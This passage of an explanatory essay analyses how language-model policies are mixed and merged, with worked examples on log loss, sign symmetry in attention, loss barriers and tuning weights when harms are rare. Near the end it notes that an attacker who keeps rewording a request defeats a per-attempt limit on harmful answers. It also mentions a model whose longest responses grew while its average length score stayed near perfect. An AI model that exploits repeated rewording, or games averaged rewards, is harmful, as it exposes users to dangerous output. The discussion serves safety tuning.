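Here Z is the sum of the weighted products over all responses. A weighted product of probabilities is never larger than their weighted average, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is zero or negative. The mixture's log loss is therefore no higher than the weighted average of the members' losses. This bound applies to the probability of a given text but not to the score on a task, so a mixture can still do worse on a task than any of its members. Shi and colleagues found this at coding for a mixture with nearly equal weights.

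Combining policies one word at a time can also give different probabilities from combining them over whole responses. In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, two equally weighted policies both choose opening A with probability 3/8 and opening B with probability 5/8. After A, both are equally likely to use either of two endings. After B, each gives a different ending 90% probability. The product over whole responses gives all four responses the same probability, so B should appear half the time. A word-by-word mixture chooses B 5/8 of the time because it doesn't account for the later disagreement. The remedy is to generate several responses and accept or reject each in turn according to how much the policies disagreed along the way. In small problems where the team could calculate the error exactly, the first accept-or-reject step removed about 70% to 95% of it.

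Merging lacks even the guarantee about average loss. Shi and colleagues point to attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words matter. It multiplies two sets of parameters, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. Suppose these parameters are 2 and 3 in one model and −2 and −3 in another. Both products are 6, so the models behave identically. Averaging the parameters gives 0 and 0, so the merged model's product is 0. With a weight of w on the first model and 1 − w on the second, the product is 6(2w − 1)², so equal weights are the worst choice even though the models are equally good.

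Fine-tuning from a shared starting model avoids such reversals in practice. Song and Zheng describe checking whether averaging is safe by measuring the loss barrier, the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the higher of the two models' own losses. If there is no barrier, no merge on that line is worse than the worse model, but it may still be worse than the better one. If two models score a and b on a task, with a above b, and their equal merge scores g points above the midpoint, the merge scores below the better model whenever g is less than (a − b)/2. Similarly, the simple average of two forecasts with uncorrelated errors is worse than the better forecast when the other's error variance is more than three times as large.

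Even without a barrier, equal importance need not call for equal merging weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and two equally important rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at the two maxima, (1, 1) and (3, −1). The next table shows the average reward for several ways of combining them. Values closer to zero are better.

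| Model | x, y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 1, 1 | −10.00 |
| Second specialist | 3, −1 | −4.00 |
| Equal merge | 2, 0 | −3.50 |
| Best merge (0.29 and 0.71) | 2.43, −0.43 | −2.86 |
| Best possible model | 2, −0.60 | −2.60 |

The second reward falls more steeply in y, so its specialist needs more weight. The best possible model is not on the line between the specialists, so no merge reaches it. Xie's team gets closer by training one specialist on a 60:40 mixture of the rewards and the other on a 40:60 mixture. Merging these two equally gives a model at about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal.

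Improving the specialist models can also make the merged model worse, whereas making one forecast more accurate usually improves the average. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned thousands of models on 20 image-classification tasks and found that longer training first improved the merged model and then harmed it. The specialists kept adapting to their own tasks until they interfered with one another.

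The benefit of adding members is also limited. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged between two and ten fine-tuned versions of a language model with two search methods. One method's score on a math test rose from 11.8 with two members to 15.8 with four, then fell to 15.4 with ten. They explain this with a formula familiar from forecasting. If n members have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, an equal average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which can't fall below ρσ². Lowering this variance directly improves accuracy in forecasting, where it is the variance of the errors. But the merging study applies the formula to the variance of the parameters, which has no such direct link to performance, so the measured scores are better evidence than the formula.

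### Larger differences, cheaper data and rare harms

Two differences favor learned weights. First, specialist models differ more in performance than professional forecasters, who were fairly similar in accuracy in the European survey. Of the three models that Shi and colleagues mixed, the coding model scored 41.7 on coding, compared with 26.2 and 27.4 for the other two, but only 33 on math, compared with 45.5 and 49.5. Good weights can gain much more when models differ this much.

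The other advantage is that prompts are faster to collect than quarterly data. In the earlier example, ten forecasts needed 390 observations to break even. Collecting that many quarterly observations would take almost a century, but 390 prompts are a small set. However, the cheapest scorers are the most likely to be wrong. The stronger judge used by Yang, Guo and colleagues cost 20 times as much per word as the one they trained against, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

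Rare, severe harms weaken the case for learned weights because they barely affect an average score. In an example with the two policies from the earlier table, 1% of the tuning prompts are dangerous, each answer to an ordinary prompt earns one point, and each harmful answer loses either 1 point or 100.

| Weight on harmlessness | Ordinary prompts answered | Dangerous prompts answered | Score if harm costs 1 | Score if harm costs 100 |
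|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 30% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

If the penalty for harm is one point, tuning puts all the weight on helpfulness, and the resulting model answers nine out of ten dangerous requests. Tuning on unlimited data would produce the same weights. Equal weights would happen to be much safer here.

Raising the penalty for a harm corrects the target but makes the score noisier. Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 prompts and carries a penalty of 1,000 points. It lowers the average score by 0.1, but the standard deviation of the penalty per prompt is 10. With 2,000 tuning prompts, the standard error of the average penalty is 0.22, more than twice the effect. There is also an 82% chance that the harm never appears in the tuning data, in which case it has no effect on the chosen weights.

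Averages can also hide rare failures during training. In the math experiments of Liu, Dong and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO kept an almost perfect average score for length while its longest responses grew sharply after about 400 steps. Standardizing the rewards is a poor remedy when penalties are usually zero. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, it gave such penalties as much influence as the goals they were meant to protect, so the developers did not standardize the penalties. Max–min methods protect the value with the lowest average, but that average can still hide a rare disaster.

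Developers can collect dangerous prompts deliberately instead of waiting for them, an option forecasters lack. They can then set a limit on harmful answers and tune for helpfulness only among the weights that meet it. In the example, limiting harmful answers to 5% of dangerous prompts requires a weight of at least 0.84 on harmlessness, and the mixture still answers 91% of ordinary prompts. With 200 dangerous prompts, the measured rate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true 5%.

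The limit is again a choice that can't be derived from the tuning data. The limit also applies to a single attempt, while an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, 20 attempts would produce at least one 64% of the time.
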